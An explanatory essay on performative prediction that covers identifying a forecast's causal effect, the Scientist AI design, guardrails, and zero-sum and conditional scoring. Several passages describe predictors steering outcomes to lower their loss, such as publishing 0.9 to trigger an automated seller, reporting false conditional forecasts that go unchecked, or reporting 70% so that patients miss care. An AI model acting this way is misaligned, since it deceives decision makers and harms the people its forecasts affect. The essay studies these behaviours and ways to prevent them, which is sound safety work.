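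Their Example 3.1 has a linear direct part and a forecaster that may contain a quadratic term. Say that the true relationship is Y = 2x + 0.5ŷ, leaving out the noise, and that an analyst knows it has the form ax + bŷ but doesn't know a or b. First let the forecaster include the quadratic term, with s(x) = x² + x. A case with x = 1 receives a forecast of 2 and has an outcome of 3, and a case with x = 2 receives a forecast of 6 and has an outcome of 7. The analyst can write down two equations:

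a + 2b = 3

2a + 6b = 7

Doubling the first equation and subtracting it from the second gives 2b = 1, so b = 0.5 and a = 2. This is the only solution, and it matches the true values.

Now remove the quadratic term, so that s(x) = x. The two cases have forecasts of 1 and 2 and outcomes of 2.5 and 5:

a + b = 2.5

2a + 2b = 5

The second equation is the first one doubled. Any a and b that add up to 2.5 will fit both equations and every further case from the same forecaster. The analyst could conclude that the forecast has its true effect (a = 2, b = 0.5), has no effect (a = 2.5, b = 0) or accounts for the whole outcome (a = 0, b = 2.5). If the developers then deploy a new forecaster with s(x) = 3x, the true outcome for a case with x = 1 is 3.5, while the other two pairs of values give 2.5 and 7.5.

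Mendler-Dünner and colleagues expect this condition to hold fairly often, because modern machine-learning models are usually more complex than the relationships they describe. But the method depends on the assumption about the direct part being correct. Suppose forecasts had no effect and the outcome followed Y = 2.5x + 0.5x². The forecaster with the quadratic term would then produce the same records as before, and an analyst who assumed a linear direct part would report an effect of 0.5 that doesn't exist.

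Accuracy also conflicts with identifying the effect. In the example, the forecast that is correct once published solves ŷ = 2x + 0.5ŷ, which gives ŷ = 4x. This fixed point is linear in x, so a forecaster that reaches it in every situation produces the case with no unique solution. The same is true for any direct part g and any b other than 1, since the fixed point is g(x)/(1 − b), a multiple of g. The extra complexity that identifies the effect therefore has to come from the forecaster's errors, which training is normally meant to remove.

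### Forecasts that take only a few values

If a forecaster issues only a few labels, such as "low" and "high", its forecast jumps even when the underlying conditions change gradually. Suppose the service measures how bad the overnight news is on a continuous scale and publishes "high" once the measure reaches 2. The news itself raises the event's probability smoothly, from 0.2 at a measure of 0 to 0.4 at a measure of 2. If the event happens on 40% of the mornings just below 2 and on 80% of those just above it, the news can't account for the difference, because it is almost the same on both sides. The label must have added the 40 points. Econometricians call this comparison a *regression discontinuity design*.

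Proposition 6 extends the idea from the boundary to every situation. It assumes that the features are continuous, that at least two forecast values occur, and that the contributions of the features and the forecast are smooth and add up. Where the forecast stays the same, any change in the outcome must come from the features, so the analyst can trace their direct effect. The jump in the outcome where the forecast changes then gives the forecast's effect. The proof draws partly on *Causal Estimation with Functional Confounders* (Puli, Perotte and Ranganath, 2021), which studies the general problem of estimating an effect when the data completely determine the confounding variable.

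If the contributions aren't additive, the jump gives the effect only for cases close to the boundary. This restriction matters for yes-or-no events because probabilities can't exceed 1. A label that adds 40 percentage points to a probability of 0.4 can't add 40 to one of 0.8. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues therefore recommend changing a deployed model gradually and staying close to forecasts it has already made.

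A forecast rounded to a whole percentage is also discrete, but its jumps are so small that their effect is hard to detect. With the hundred programs whose thresholds lie evenly between 0 and 1, a rise of one percentage point in the forecast raises the event's probability by 0.6 points. By the earlier formula, detecting a jump of that size takes about 100,000 cases on each side, all close to a rounding boundary. The jump that matters here is in the forecast, which is separate from any jump in the consumer's rule.

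Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023), in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, tried two of these strategies on Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System. The system scores pupils on their chance of graduating on time and labels them "high risk" if the score, plus a margin for error, falls below 0.785. Schools are supposed to help those pupils first. The researchers compared pupils just on either side of the cutoff and estimated that the high-risk label raised the chance of graduating by 4.8 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval ran from −2 to 11.6 points, so the true effect could be zero.

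They then trained one model to predict graduation from the pupils' features alone and another from the features together with the system's own score and label. Both had a squared error of 0.052, so there was no evidence that the forecasts affected graduation. But each year's scores were a deterministic function of the features, so pupils with the same features got different scores only because the system was retrained each year. Perdomo, Britton and colleagues acknowledge that the test may have failed simply because of a lack of overlap. Even with a decade of records from an entire state, they could not tell whether the forecasts had no effect or had one that the data could not identify.

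Hardt and Mendler-Dünner note in their survey of the field that the guarantees fail when the forecaster is continuous and deterministic, and they call identifiability an important practical obstacle to learning from observational data.

### The census experiments

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues tested the theory on semi-synthetic data that combined real people's records with a simulated effect of the forecasts. They took 2018 census records of about 196,000 Californians, with features such as age, education and occupation, and fitted a first forecaster to predict income. They then generated new outcomes by adding b times the forecast to a linear function of the features, plus noise. A second forecaster, trained on randomly shuffled incomes, gave very different forecasts and served as the newly deployed model. They checked whether a meta-model trained on outcomes under the first forecaster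 could predict outcomes under the second.

In the first experiment the forecaster was linear and deterministic, so the effect was not identifiable, and giving the meta-model the recorded forecast made its predictions worse under a second forecaster. The forecast was almost identical to the direct effect of the features, so the meta-model learned to predict the outcome as (1 + b)ŷ, using the forecast alone. For example, if the direct effect for one person is 1 and b = 0.5, the first forecaster predicts 1 and the outcome is 1.5. If the second forecaster predicts 0, the outcome is 1. The meta-model that uses the forecast then predicts 0, an error of 1, while one that uses only the features predicts 1.5, an error of 0.5.

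In general, the first error equals the gap between the direct part and the new forecast, and the second equals b times that gap. The meta-model with access to the forecasts therefore did badly even when the forecasts had hardly any effect. When an effect is unidentifiable, a learner may miss it or greatly overestimate it. The learning algorithm, not the data, determines which of the equally good explanations the learner adopts.

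Each of three changes to the first forecaster solved the problem: adding random noise to its forecasts, giving it quadratic terms, and rounding its forecasts to four values. With each change, the meta-model that used the forecast did as well as a model trained directly on outcomes under the second forecaster. The model that used only the features became less accurate as b increased.

Further tests examined how much randomness or complexity the method needed. With the full dataset, even a small amount of noise was enough. When the direct part was a neural network with three hidden units, including the forecast started to help clearly once the forecaster had more than three. With 5,000 training cases, the errors grew and became more variable as the new forecaster differed more from the old one. The method also worked fairly well when the assumed form of the response was wrong, on the income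 data and two other datasets, although including the forecast slightly reduced accuracy when its effect was very weak.

These experiments show that ordinary supervised learning can recover a performative effect when the conditions hold but can fail badly otherwise. They don't show how often real forecasts meet the conditions, because the researchers wrote the response formula themselves.

### Where the model does not fit

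The graph has no arrow from the forecast to the features. A market would need one, because a sale prompted by today's forecast lowers the price that the service observes tomorrow morning. Each forecast must also affect only its own case. If selling one asset lowers the prices of others, changing a single forecast has a different effect from deploying a new model that changes every forecast.

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues consider a version with spill-over, in which each person's outcome depends partly on the average forecast for that person's neighbours. Suppose a person's own forecast has a weight of 0.4 and the neighbours' average a weight of 0.2. If neighbours are similar enough to receive the same forecast, a meta-model trained on the whole population estimates a combined effect of 0.6, which is the right figure for predicting what a new model will do. An experiment that changed one person's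 forecast at a time would measure only 0.4. But the meta-model still needs one of the conditions for identifiability.

The analyst must also know every feature that affects both the forecast and the outcome, which is hard when the forecaster is a large model whose inputs include the morning's news. Only properly randomised forecasts avoid this requirement. Propositions 5 and 6 depend on separability, but the impossibility result and the remedy of randomising do not.

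Treating cases as independent also ignores a possible source of evidence. *Causal Inference out of Control* (Cheng, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2024) shows that repeated interaction can identify a platform's effect on its users even if the platform's actions are deterministic. Suppose the service's forecast blends this morning's news with yesterday's forecast. Two mornings with the same news can then have different forecasts because the previous days' forecasts differed, and comparing their outcomes gives the effect of the forecast.

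This works only if outside events keep disturbing the system and the platform responds to them. Cheng and colleagues prove that disturbances at two successive time steps are enough, whereas a single one generally isn't. They also assume that the past affects the next outcome only through the current state and the platform's latest action. If old news still moves the price in a way the current state doesn't capture, two mornings with the same news are no longer comparable, and the analyst again can't tell whether the news or the forecast was responsible.

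## The view that training decides, whatever the consumers do

Suppose the service randomises its forecasts for a few weeks and learns the automated seller's response curve exactly. On one view, whether it then publishes 0.9 to get the lower loss depends only on its training. If training never gives a predictor credit for what its forecasts cause, the predictor has no incentive to exploit the seller, however quickly, regularly or heavily the seller responds.

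The most detailed version of this view is the Scientist AI, a design that Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) set out in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. It comes mainly from LawZero, a nonprofit that works on safe-by-design AI. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) warns that training a system to imitate people and optimise outcomes can make it goal-directed in ways nobody intended. The paper lists requirements and argues for what would follow from them, but doesn't present a finished system.

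### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

The design centres on the *Predictor*, a model that takes a question and returns a probability. Its target is the Bayesian posterior, the probability that follows from a set of starting beliefs (the prior) and a fixed dataset. The training objective measures how far the Predictor is from that target and is zero only when the two agree. Bengio and colleagues also want every record labelled as either an observation or something that somebody said. A newspaper's claim that a bank is insolvent would enter the dataset as the fact that the newspaper printed it. The Predictor then has to estimate the probability that the bank is insolvent, instead of learning to write what newspapers write.

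Training must be consequence-invariant, which rules out some ordinary practices. The developers must fix the dataset before training begins and add nothing to it from the Predictor's own deployment. They may not choose among checkpoints (versions of the model saved during training) by how well each one's published forecasts later turned out. The objective also may not reward consequences that the Predictor merely expects. A firm that runs several predictors for a year and keeps the one with the lowest Brier loss breaks these rules, even if it doesn't know about the seller.

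Bengio and colleagues also state the requirement mathematically. They consider relabellings of possible futures that leave the past unchanged and that the prior can't distinguish from the original. For any such relabelling, training must treat a Predictor and its relabelled counterpart the same way. Their example is a number that moves up or down by 1 at each step, with the probability of moving up equal to the published forecast as long as that forecast lies between 0.25 and 0.75. Every forecast in that range is a fixed point, so a forecaster with a goal could steer the number towards that goal while remaining perfectly accurate.

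Swapping up and down gives a mirror image of the same world. A Predictor that respects this symmetry and forecasts 0.7 when the number is at −5 must forecast 0.3 when it is at +5, so it can't push the number towards +10 from both places. It could still push the number towards 0, which is its own mirror image. The protection depends on how many such symmetries exist. The seller's market has no obvious one, because its two fixed points are not equally predictable, so protection there has to come mostly from the ban on rewarding consequences.

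The design does not try to hide the influence from the Predictor. The Predictor must learn to answer questions about do(forecast = 0.9), and setting the forecast is allowed to change its answers about the future but not about the past. To help teach this, Bengio and colleagues suggest creating toy situations in which a forecast affects its own outcome and adding the results to the dataset. An identifiable response is an advantage because the design needs an accurate response curve to decide what to publish.

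Separate code, the *scaffold*, makes that decision. It queries the Predictor about what would follow each possible forecast and looks for a fixed point. For the automated seller, it would find two, 0.3 and 0.9, and it must choose between them by an explicit rule that people can audit, such as preferring the forecast with the lower predicted probability of harm. If harm means a close below the set price, this rule selects 0.3. With the buyer that steps in at 0.5, no forecast is a fixed point, but the scaffold can look for the forecast with the smallest error. That forecast is just under 0.5, say 0.49, after which the event happens 70% of the time.

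An explicit rule can still be bad, but an auditor can read it and object. For example, a scaffold that always published the fixed point with the lowest expected Brier loss would choose 0.9, as an outcome-scored predictor might. The scaffold also includes a *guardrail*, which compares publishing a forecast with publishing nothing. It withholds any forecast that would raise the log-odds of harm (the logarithm of p/(1 − p)) by a set amount. Publishing 0.9 to the seller would raise the log-odds by about 3.0, while publishing 0.3 would not change them.

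In *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, Heitzig (2026) proposes a way to avoid choosing between fixed points. The system reports a set of probabilities, and readers may act on any part of it. The set must contain exactly the probabilities that could result, including the result if readers ignore the report. Heitzig proves that a smallest such set always exists. For the seller, it contains only 0.3, provided the program stays idle when it receives no forecast. A variant includes every fixed point, but a program built to take a single number would need a new response rule to use it.

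### What the theorem bounds

Training begins from random settings and passes through many imperfect Predictors on the way to the posterior. The theorem of Bengio and colleagues limits the chance that any given step produces a dangerous one. A Predictor is dangerous if publishing its forecasts, even behind the guardrail, would raise the log-odds of a specified harm by more than an accepted limit, compared with publishing nothing. The bound is

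probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R.

Among Predictors with random initial settings, R is the largest share that are dangerous at any level of training loss. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a million and C were 100, the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in 10,000.

The proof takes only a few lines because the result depends almost entirely on the assumptions, and nobody can compute C or R directly. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because serious harm requires many errors that fit together. They imagine a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot that would have to approve 100 harmful messages to each of 100 users. If 1% of Predictors made any given one of these errors, and the errors were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be 10 to the power of −20,000. These figures are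 only an illustration, and the theorem does not assume independence. They argue that C should be small because training contains no signal pointing towards the dangerous Predictors, so it could favour them only by accident.

Automated consumers challenge the argument about R, because Bengio and colleagues have in mind harms that a single mistaken forecast is unlikely to cause. A single forecast of 0.5 triggers the automated seller, and it could trigger half the market where many programs share a threshold. In the chatbot arithmetic, a harm that needs one error instead of 10,000 has a share of 1%. The error would have to be large, since the guardrail must miss a rise of about 3.0 in the log-odds, but one large error on one question barely changes an average loss over a vast number of questions. The design requires training to give substantial weight to questions about harm, which helps only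 if the particular question that matters receives that weight.

Small effects can also accumulate. A program that reads a forecast every minute reads 1,440 a day. If each forecast raised the log-odds of harm by 0.01, too little to trigger any sensible guardrail, and the effects added up, the day's total would be 14.4. Even a perfect Predictor could exceed the limit this way. Bengio and colleagues treat this as a separate assumption to check for each deployment, and they suggest dividing a total risk budget among the forecasts.

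The assumption about C can be doubted for a different reason. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) lists several ways in which a predictor could come to exploit its influence even though no training signal runs through the effects of its forecasts. Consequence-invariant training rules out some of them, such as selection among competing models by results, but it can't rule out generalisation. A model might learn from purely historical data to look for whichever forecast will score best. On that data the habit produces honest forecasts, because nothing the model reports can change the outcome. Once the model is in use, the same habit would lead it to publish 0.9. Bengio and colleagues answer that such a model would still need a rare pattern of errors to get past the guardrail. This is a claim about how neural networks generalise, and their paper doesn't test it experimentally.

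### Consequences that enter the next dataset

Each training run uses a fixed dataset, but the next run may use a larger one that includes what happened after the earlier Predictor's forecasts. A service that publishes a forecast every minute adds 525,600 forecasts and their outcomes a year, and fast programs that read the forecasts would have helped produce many of those outcomes. Banning feedback within a run might seem to achieve little if the feedback arrives between runs.

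Bengio and colleagues reply that the new Predictor must explain the outcomes like any other observations. The earlier Predictor gains nothing by shaping them, since it was trained only on data that its forecasts could not affect.

The automated seller shows why this is a good reply. Suppose the first scaffold published 0.9 on 1,000 mornings and the event happened on 900 of them. Every candidate in the second run is fitted to those same 1,000 records, so none gets credit for making the mornings predictable. A candidate that expects the event 90% of the time after a published 0.9 fits the records better than one that expects it 30% of the time, because it is right about the seller. More records or more frequent retraining would not change this. If this kind of retraining settles, it settles on a stable model, and 0.3 is just as stable as 0.9.

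Comparisons between runs are more dangerous. If the firm with several predictors retrained each one on records from that predictor's own copy of the market, then kept the one with the lowest loss, it would still be selecting for influence, even though each loss describes a fixed dataset. The paper's objective would avoid this, because it measures only the distance from the posterior and could reach zero for every predictor. In practice, nobody can compute the exact posterior, and ordinary measures of loss also include how unpredictable the events are. Bengio and colleagues explicitly rule out letting deployment outcomes shape the selection of future Predictors, which forbids this comparison, but a developer could easily make it without noticing.

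The reply also doesn't guarantee that the new data are neutral. In the formal model, a Predictor's forecasts can't have affected its own dataset, but an earlier Predictor's forecasts can have. The argument also requires that nobody has assembled the data to bring about a particular effect. Bengio and colleagues think this would be difficult to do on purpose and very unlikely to happen by accident, and they exclude such attacks from their analysis. If training did produce one of the rare dangerous Predictors, fast consumers would let its forecasts determine a large part of its successor's data.

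An honest system can distort the evidence too. If a scaffold always chooses 0.3, the next Predictor can't learn about the seller from the scaffold's records, so its beliefs about the seller come from the prior and any toy cases the developers have added.

### Forecasts conditional on the consumer's action

The service could also publish two conditional probabilities instead of one, 0.9 if the program sells and 0.3 if it does not. Both remain correct whatever the service publishes, because in the example the forecast affects the price only through the sale.

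Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, show that this can give a correct answer to a question that otherwise has none. In their simplified example, policymakers impose social distancing if the forecast probability of many Covid-19 cases exceeds 0.5. Distancing is certain to prevent a wave that would otherwise be certain to come. As with the buyer that steps in at 0.5, no single probability can be correct. The correct conditional forecast is a probability of 1 without distancing and 0 with it.

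Boeken and colleagues prove that the causal graph alone guarantees a correct conditional forecast only if the action separates the forecast from the outcome, which means the forecast can affect the outcome only through the action. If other traders also read the service's figures and sell on their own account, the probability of a low close still depends on the forecast, even given that the program sells.

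Machine consumers make this condition easier to satisfy. A log shows whether a program sold and when, whereas a driver's response to a traffic forecast is hard to define exactly. If the response rule is also public, the service can work out in advance which of its conditional forecasts will apply. For a hundred programs with different thresholds, it would not need a forecast for every combination of sales, because the total share of the position sold determines the effect on the price. The regularity that makes the influence easy to learn also makes it easier to exclude from the question the service is asked. However, the consumers would need new rules, because "sell if the probability reaches 0.5" doesn't cover a forecast with two probabilities.

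Conditional forecasts also give forecasters a new way to mislead. Boeken and colleagues and Hudson both use a 2010 example from Othman and Sandholm. A decision maker wants an event to happen and can take one of two actions. The event has a probability of 0.5 after the first and 0.25 after the second. If the forecaster reports both figures honestly, the decision maker takes the first action and the average Brier loss is 0.25. If the forecaster instead reports 0.2 for the first action and the correct 0.25 for the second, the decision maker takes the second and the average loss falls to about 0.19. Because nobody takes the first action, the false figure is never checked against an outcome.

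In Hudson's hospital example, an intensive care unit gives extra care to patients whose predicted chance of dying is over 70%. For one type of patient, the true chance is 90% without the extra care and 20% with it. Under gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting a neural network in small steps, the forecast would swing back and forth across the threshold. A predictor that somehow found the forecast with the lowest loss would report exactly 70%, and the patients would not get the extra care. Conditional forecasts alone don't solve this, because a death rate of 90% is easier to predict than one of 20%. The forecaster does best by reporting 90% without extra care and an even higher figure with it.

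Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary scores such as the Brier loss can't guarantee correct conditional forecasts in general, even if a forecast affects the outcome only through the action. They analyse a method that scores several forecasts as a group, and another that rewards the forecaster mainly for good results, with a smaller bonus for accuracy. In the two-action example, the reward could be 0.2 × (1 − Brier loss), plus 1 if the event happens. The honest forecast would then receive 0.65 on average and the deceptive one about 0.41. But this second method requires someone to specify which results are good, and it gives the forecaster an explicit stake in the outcome, which consequence-invariant training is meant to exclude.

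### Scores that cancel a shared effect

Hudson keeps the ordinary score but makes two or more predictors compete. Each predictor's score is its own accuracy minus the average accuracy of the others, so the scores always add up to zero. A predictor that steers the decision maker towards a more predictable result makes the task easier for its rivals too, so the gain cancels out.

In one version, the decision maker looks at the most favourable forecast for each action and takes the action that looks best. The table applies this to the two-action example, with two predictors that both know the true probabilities and report 0.25 for the second action:

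| Reports for the first action | Action taken | Loss of predictor A | Loss of predictor B | A's zero-sum score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both report 0.5 | First | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| A reports 0.2, B reports 0.5 | First | 0.34 | 0.25 | −0.09 |
| Both report 0.2 | Second | 0.1875 | 0.1875 | 0 |

Predictor A gains nothing by lying alone. If both predictors lie, either can gain 0.09 by switching to the truth, so joint lying is not an equilibrium. Hudson proves that in every equilibrium the decision maker takes the action that is truly best. Among scores that treat all actions, outcomes and predictors alike, only zero-sum ones can achieve this, so developers are unlikely to create the right incentive by accident.

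The same cancellation would apply to the automated seller. If two predictors know the response curve and see the published figure, the selling lowers both of their losses equally. Their zero-sum scores stay at zero, so neither has a reason to prefer the selling.

Hudson tested the method on small neural networks in an artificial environment with eight actions and eight outcomes. A simple program chose the action from the networks' forecasts, and the training signal included the forecasts' effect on that choice. With an ordinary score, the networks became very accurate about whichever action the program chose, but their accuracy across all actions rose early and then fell sharply, and the results for the decision maker stopped improving. With a zero-sum score, both kept improving. Zero-sum training also reduced manipulation in networks that had already learned it. The decision-making program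 stayed the same throughout, so the difference came from the score. This supports the view that training decides, at least in a setting where the experimenter supplied the incentive directly.

The cancellation depends on the predictors having the same beliefs. Suppose B knows nothing and reports 0.5 for both actions, and the decision maker averages the two predictors' reports. After the first action, A and B both have a loss of 0.25. After the second, A's loss is 0.1875 and B's is 0.25, so A leads by 0.0625. A can secure that lead by reporting 0.2 for the first action, because the averages are then 0.35 for the first action and 0.375 for the second. Having a model compete against a copy of itself reduces the problem. Hudson's experiments tried this with an identical copy and, separately, with slightly different forecasts produced by randomly switching off parts of the network.

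In an online discussion of the work, Hudson doubted that training a large model only on cases where its forecasts have no effect could teach it how to behave when they do. Human decisions would probably cost too much to use at scale, so Hudson suggested adding cases to the early training data in which the model could influence simple AI decision makers. Older models could generate many of these cases. The model might learn to behave well only in those artificial cases, though Hudson considers that a somewhat unnatural way for it to generalise. Training with simple automated consumers would then be inexpensive, and their fixed rules would let developers check whether a model that could exploit them had stopped doing so.

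## Whether real forecasts vary enough to reveal the response

The proof that past records can't identify a forecast's effect assumes that the forecaster always produces the same forecast from the same features. The argument that the effect is easy to learn requires deployed forecasters to violate that assumption, and by enough that similar mornings get forecasts on both sides of the seller's 0.5 threshold. If they don't, the seller's speed and regularity don't help a learner.

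### Where the variation comes from

| Source | Can the same features lead to different forecasts? | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Sampled outputs | Yes, at random | The spread may be too narrow to cross the threshold |
| Model updates | Yes, but only between versions | The market may change over the same period |
| Rounding | No | It adds jumps, which help only with further assumptions |
| Deliberate randomisation | Yes, at random | Someone has to be willing to publish the random figures |

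A language model that samples its answers can produce 0.42 on one run and 0.48 on the next from identical news. This variation is unrelated to the market, so it works as well as an experiment within its range, but that range is often too narrow. Suppose the possible forecasts for a given morning are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.05. If their average is 0.45, the forecast reaches 0.5 on about one morning in six, and seven such mornings take about six weeks. If the average is 0.30, the forecast reaches 0.5 about once in 86 years. If the operator averages ten independent runs to get a steadier forecast, the one-in-six rate falls to about one in 1,300.

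Model updates produce larger differences, but their timing isn't random. Developers may replace a model because the market has changed, so comparing outcomes before and after the update can mix the effects of the two changes. It is safer to run both versions on the same cases and look at where they disagree.

Von Beschwitz and colleagues did this with machine-read news ratings. The vendor, RavenPack, launched its service in April 2009, released improved versions in 2011 and 2012, and ran each version on old articles as well. The later software gave low relevance ratings to some articles that the earlier software had rated highly relevant to a company. Prices moved after those articles, and the market corrected the movements after 30 seconds. Among articles that the later software rated relevant, the share of the two-minute price reaction that came in the first five seconds was 1.3 percentage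 points (about 10%) higher for those the earlier software had also recognised as relevant than for those it had missed.

The articles that weak software misreads might differ from the rest in ways that also affect prices. To check, von Beschwitz and colleagues repeated the comparison on articles from before the launch, when no trader could have received the ratings, and found no significant difference. A learner that has only its own forecasts and their outcomes cannot run this check.

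Deliberate randomisation avoids these problems, and it doesn't always reduce accuracy. Either 0.3 or 0.9 would be a correct forecast for the asset once published, so the service could toss a coin each morning to choose between them and always be correct. But it would set off the selling on half of the mornings, and it would first need a reason to suspect that the second fixed point exists.

A limited number of random forecasts can't reveal small effects. Gower-Winter and Krempl call the set of effects that a given number can't detect the *region of indistinguishability*. By their formula, 100 random forecasts on each side are too few to detect a rise of less than about 13 percentage points from a rate of 0.30. With 10,000 on each side, the limit is about 1.3 points. The seller's 60-point effect is far above both limits, while a one-point effect from a human crowd is below both.

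### Mornings on either side of the threshold

A hard threshold in the consumer can reveal the effect even if the forecaster is deterministic and never rounds. Suppose the service again measures the overnight news on a continuous scale, but its forecast now rises smoothly with the measure and reaches 0.5 when the measure is 2. On a morning at 1.99, the forecast is just under 0.5, the program stays idle, and the event happens 30% of the time. At 2.01, the forecast is just over 0.5, the program sells, and the event happens 90% of the time. The news is almost the same on both mornings, so it can't plausibly account for a difference of 60 percentage points.

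Mendler-Dünner and colleagues used a jump in the forecast to identify its effect. Moving the jump into the consumer's rule extends their argument, because their Proposition 6 covers only forecasts that take discrete values. The extension doesn't contradict their impossibility proof. The rival explanation, that the news alone causes the whole effect, would require the direct effect of the news to jump by 60 points at exactly the measure where the forecast reaches 0.5. Assuming that the direct effect is continuous rules this out.

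A model update would make the rival explanation even less plausible. Suppose the new version's forecast reaches 0.5 at a measure of 2.4 instead of 2, and the event rate on mornings between those values falls from 90% to 30% after the update. The jump has then moved with the forecast, even though the news on those mornings is the same kind as before.

This gives determinism a use that the sample-size arithmetic did not cover. A sharp threshold in a fixed place helps, even if the program sometimes departs from its rule. The seller that departs from its rule on one morning in five still produces a clear jump, but a hundred programs that always follow their rules do not if their thresholds are evenly spread.

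Because the jump is large, the cases being compared also don't have to match as closely. If the forecasts are spread evenly between 0 and 1, 5% of them fall between 0.45 and 0.50 and another 5% between 0.50 and 0.55, so it takes about 140 mornings to collect seven cases on each side. The news is slightly worse in the upper group. Even if it raised the event rate point for point with the forecast, it would add only about 5 points to the seller's 60, though that would be enough to hide a one-point effect. Analysts normally fit a line on each side of the threshold to remove this bias, but to measure a one-point effect, the lines would have to be accurate to a fraction of a point.

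In *Algorithm is Experiment*, Narita and Yata (2021) extend threshold comparisons to algorithms with many inputs. They average the decisions an algorithm would make on slightly altered versions of a case, and take the limit as the alterations shrink to zero. They prove that the effect for that case is identifiable only if this limit is strictly between 0 and 1. For a deterministic algorithm, this happens only at a boundary, where tiny changes in the inputs flip the decision. In practice, the analyst alters the inputs at random, reruns the algorithm many times and keeps the cases in which the decision sometimes changes. The method would apply to the seller if the decision were defined as whether the forecast reaches 0.5.

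Restricting the comparison in this way can reverse a conclusion. Narita and Yata studied American relief funding for hospitals during the Covid-19 pandemic, which the government allocated by a fixed eligibility rule. A simple regression suggested that each extra $1 million allowed a hospital to take 5.58 more Covid-19 patients. Their own method found no effect or a negative one. However, the analyst must be able to run the algorithm to use this method, and it works most naturally with numerical inputs, because it is less obvious how to make a slight change to a news article than to a number.

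### When the threshold comparison fails

Everything else that affects the outcome has to be continuous at the threshold. *Designing Discontinuities* (2023) adds a second condition, that nobody can precisely control which side a case falls on. This condition would fail if a staff member raised borderline forecasts above 0.5 after hearing a worrying rumour, because the mornings just above the threshold would then be the ones with rumours. Teachers did much the same when they moved New York exam scores over the pass mark. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine-learning textbook, gives another example, irregularities in Chilean class sizes that invalidate threshold comparisons there.

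The threshold in RavenPack's relevance scores doesn't isolate the score's effect on prices. RavenPack advised customers to ignore articles with scores below 90, and von Beschwitz and colleagues found that prices reacted to articles above 90 and not to those below. But the articles on the two sides also differ in content, because the software gives a score of at least 90 when a company's name is in the headline and a low score when the company plays only a minor part in the story. Separating the effect of the score from that of the content therefore required the comparison between software versions.

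Learning the response also requires cases on both sides of the threshold, and training can remove them. When the forecast for the asset is 0.49, the event happens 30% of the time, so correcting the error lowers the next forecast. A forecast of 0.51 is too low, so correcting it raises the next one. These corrections move forecasts away from the threshold until hardly any are left near it. The best evidence about the automated seller therefore comes early, while the forecaster is still inaccurate.

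With the buyer that steps in at 0.5, the corrections work the other way. The event happens 70% of the time after a forecast of 0.49 and 20% of the time after one of 0.51, so training keeps pushing the forecasts back across the threshold. This produces forecasts on both sides of it, which provide the evidence needed to discover the self-defeating response. Training tends to produce less of that evidence when the response is self-fulfilling, although that is the case where a predictor has the more obvious opportunity to lower its loss.

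Even a successful comparison measures the effect only for borderline news. If the service published 0.9 on a very quiet morning, eager buyers might absorb the whole sale, and no morning near the threshold would have shown this. A predictor could still extend the comparison in small steps. It could start by publishing 0.51 on mornings slightly quieter than the old borderline, which would provide evidence that the earlier records lacked.

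### Traders who read the same news

Suppose there are now two automated sellers. One reads the overnight news itself and sells if the news is bad, which raises the event's probability by 0.4. The other follows the forecast and sells if it reaches 0.5, which adds 0.2. Without either, the probability is 0.3. Bad news arrives on half of all mornings. The service normally publishes 0.9 after bad news and 0.3 otherwise, but random sampling makes it publish the other figure on one morning in ten. Over 1,000 mornings the averages are:

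| Overnight news | Published forecast | Mornings | Event rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 0.9 | 450 | 0.9 |
| Bad | 0.3 | 50 | 0.7 |
| Quiet | 0.9 | 50 | 0.5 |
| Quiet | 0.3 | 450 | 0.3 |

The event happens on 86% of mornings with a high forecast and 34% of mornings with a low one. Simply comparing the two gives an effect of 52 percentage points, but the true effect of the forecast is 20. By the usual formula, ten mornings with each forecast are enough to make the wrong answer look convincing. Comparing only bad-news mornings gives the right answer (90% against 70%), but requires 59 mornings with each forecast. Only one morning in 20 has both bad news and a low forecast, so collecting 59 takes about 1,180 mornings, or more than three years.

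If the analyst doesn't know what news the first seller reads, it is enough to know how likely each forecast was. Suppose the analyst reruns the forecaster many times on the morning's inputs, and it produces 0.9 on nine runs in ten and 0.3 on the rest. Chance then determined which figure it published that day. Comparing mornings with the same odds removes the influence of the news, including news the analyst has never seen. Narita and Yata's method uses the same principle. The analyst needs the saved inputs and the exact model, because a record of the published figures doesn't contain the odds.

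Rival forecasters cause a similar confusion. Suppose two services use the same underlying model, and each has an automated follower with half the original seller's position. Both forecasts cross 0.5 on the same mornings, so each service's records show a jump of 60 points. If one service alone changed its forecast, the event's probability would change by only about 30 points. Each service would therefore overestimate its influence by a factor of two. A threshold comparison wouldn't correct this, because the rival's forecast moves the market at the same point.

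### Speed and changing code

Quick reactions shorten the wait for outcomes, but they can make cause and effect hard to separate. RavenPack delivered its scores about 300 milliseconds after an article appeared, and the price distortions from mistaken scores disappeared after 30 seconds. A log with one row per minute would put the article, the score, the trades and the correction in the same row. If a service revises its forecast whenever the price moves, a fall in the price raises the forecast, and the higher forecast prompts more selling. Separating these two effects requires timestamps finer than the trading program's reaction time.

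Operators also change their programs. Suppose the owner raises the seller's threshold from 0.5 to 0.6 halfway through a two-year record. Forecasts of 0.55 lead to an event rate of 90% in the first year and 30% in the second. Pooling the two years gives 60%, which an analyst might mistake for a mild, graded response by a single program.

Standard tools for detecting changes in data don't solve this. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (2024) points out that they can't distinguish changes caused by forecasts from other changes. It introduces CheckerBoard, a detector for changes caused by forecasts, whose tests include three datasets with artificially added effects. A code change with a known date can also help. When the seller's owner switches it off for a month, the event rate after a forecast of 0.9 falls from 90% to 30%. This drop is good evidence of the selling's effect,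 unless the market also changed that month.

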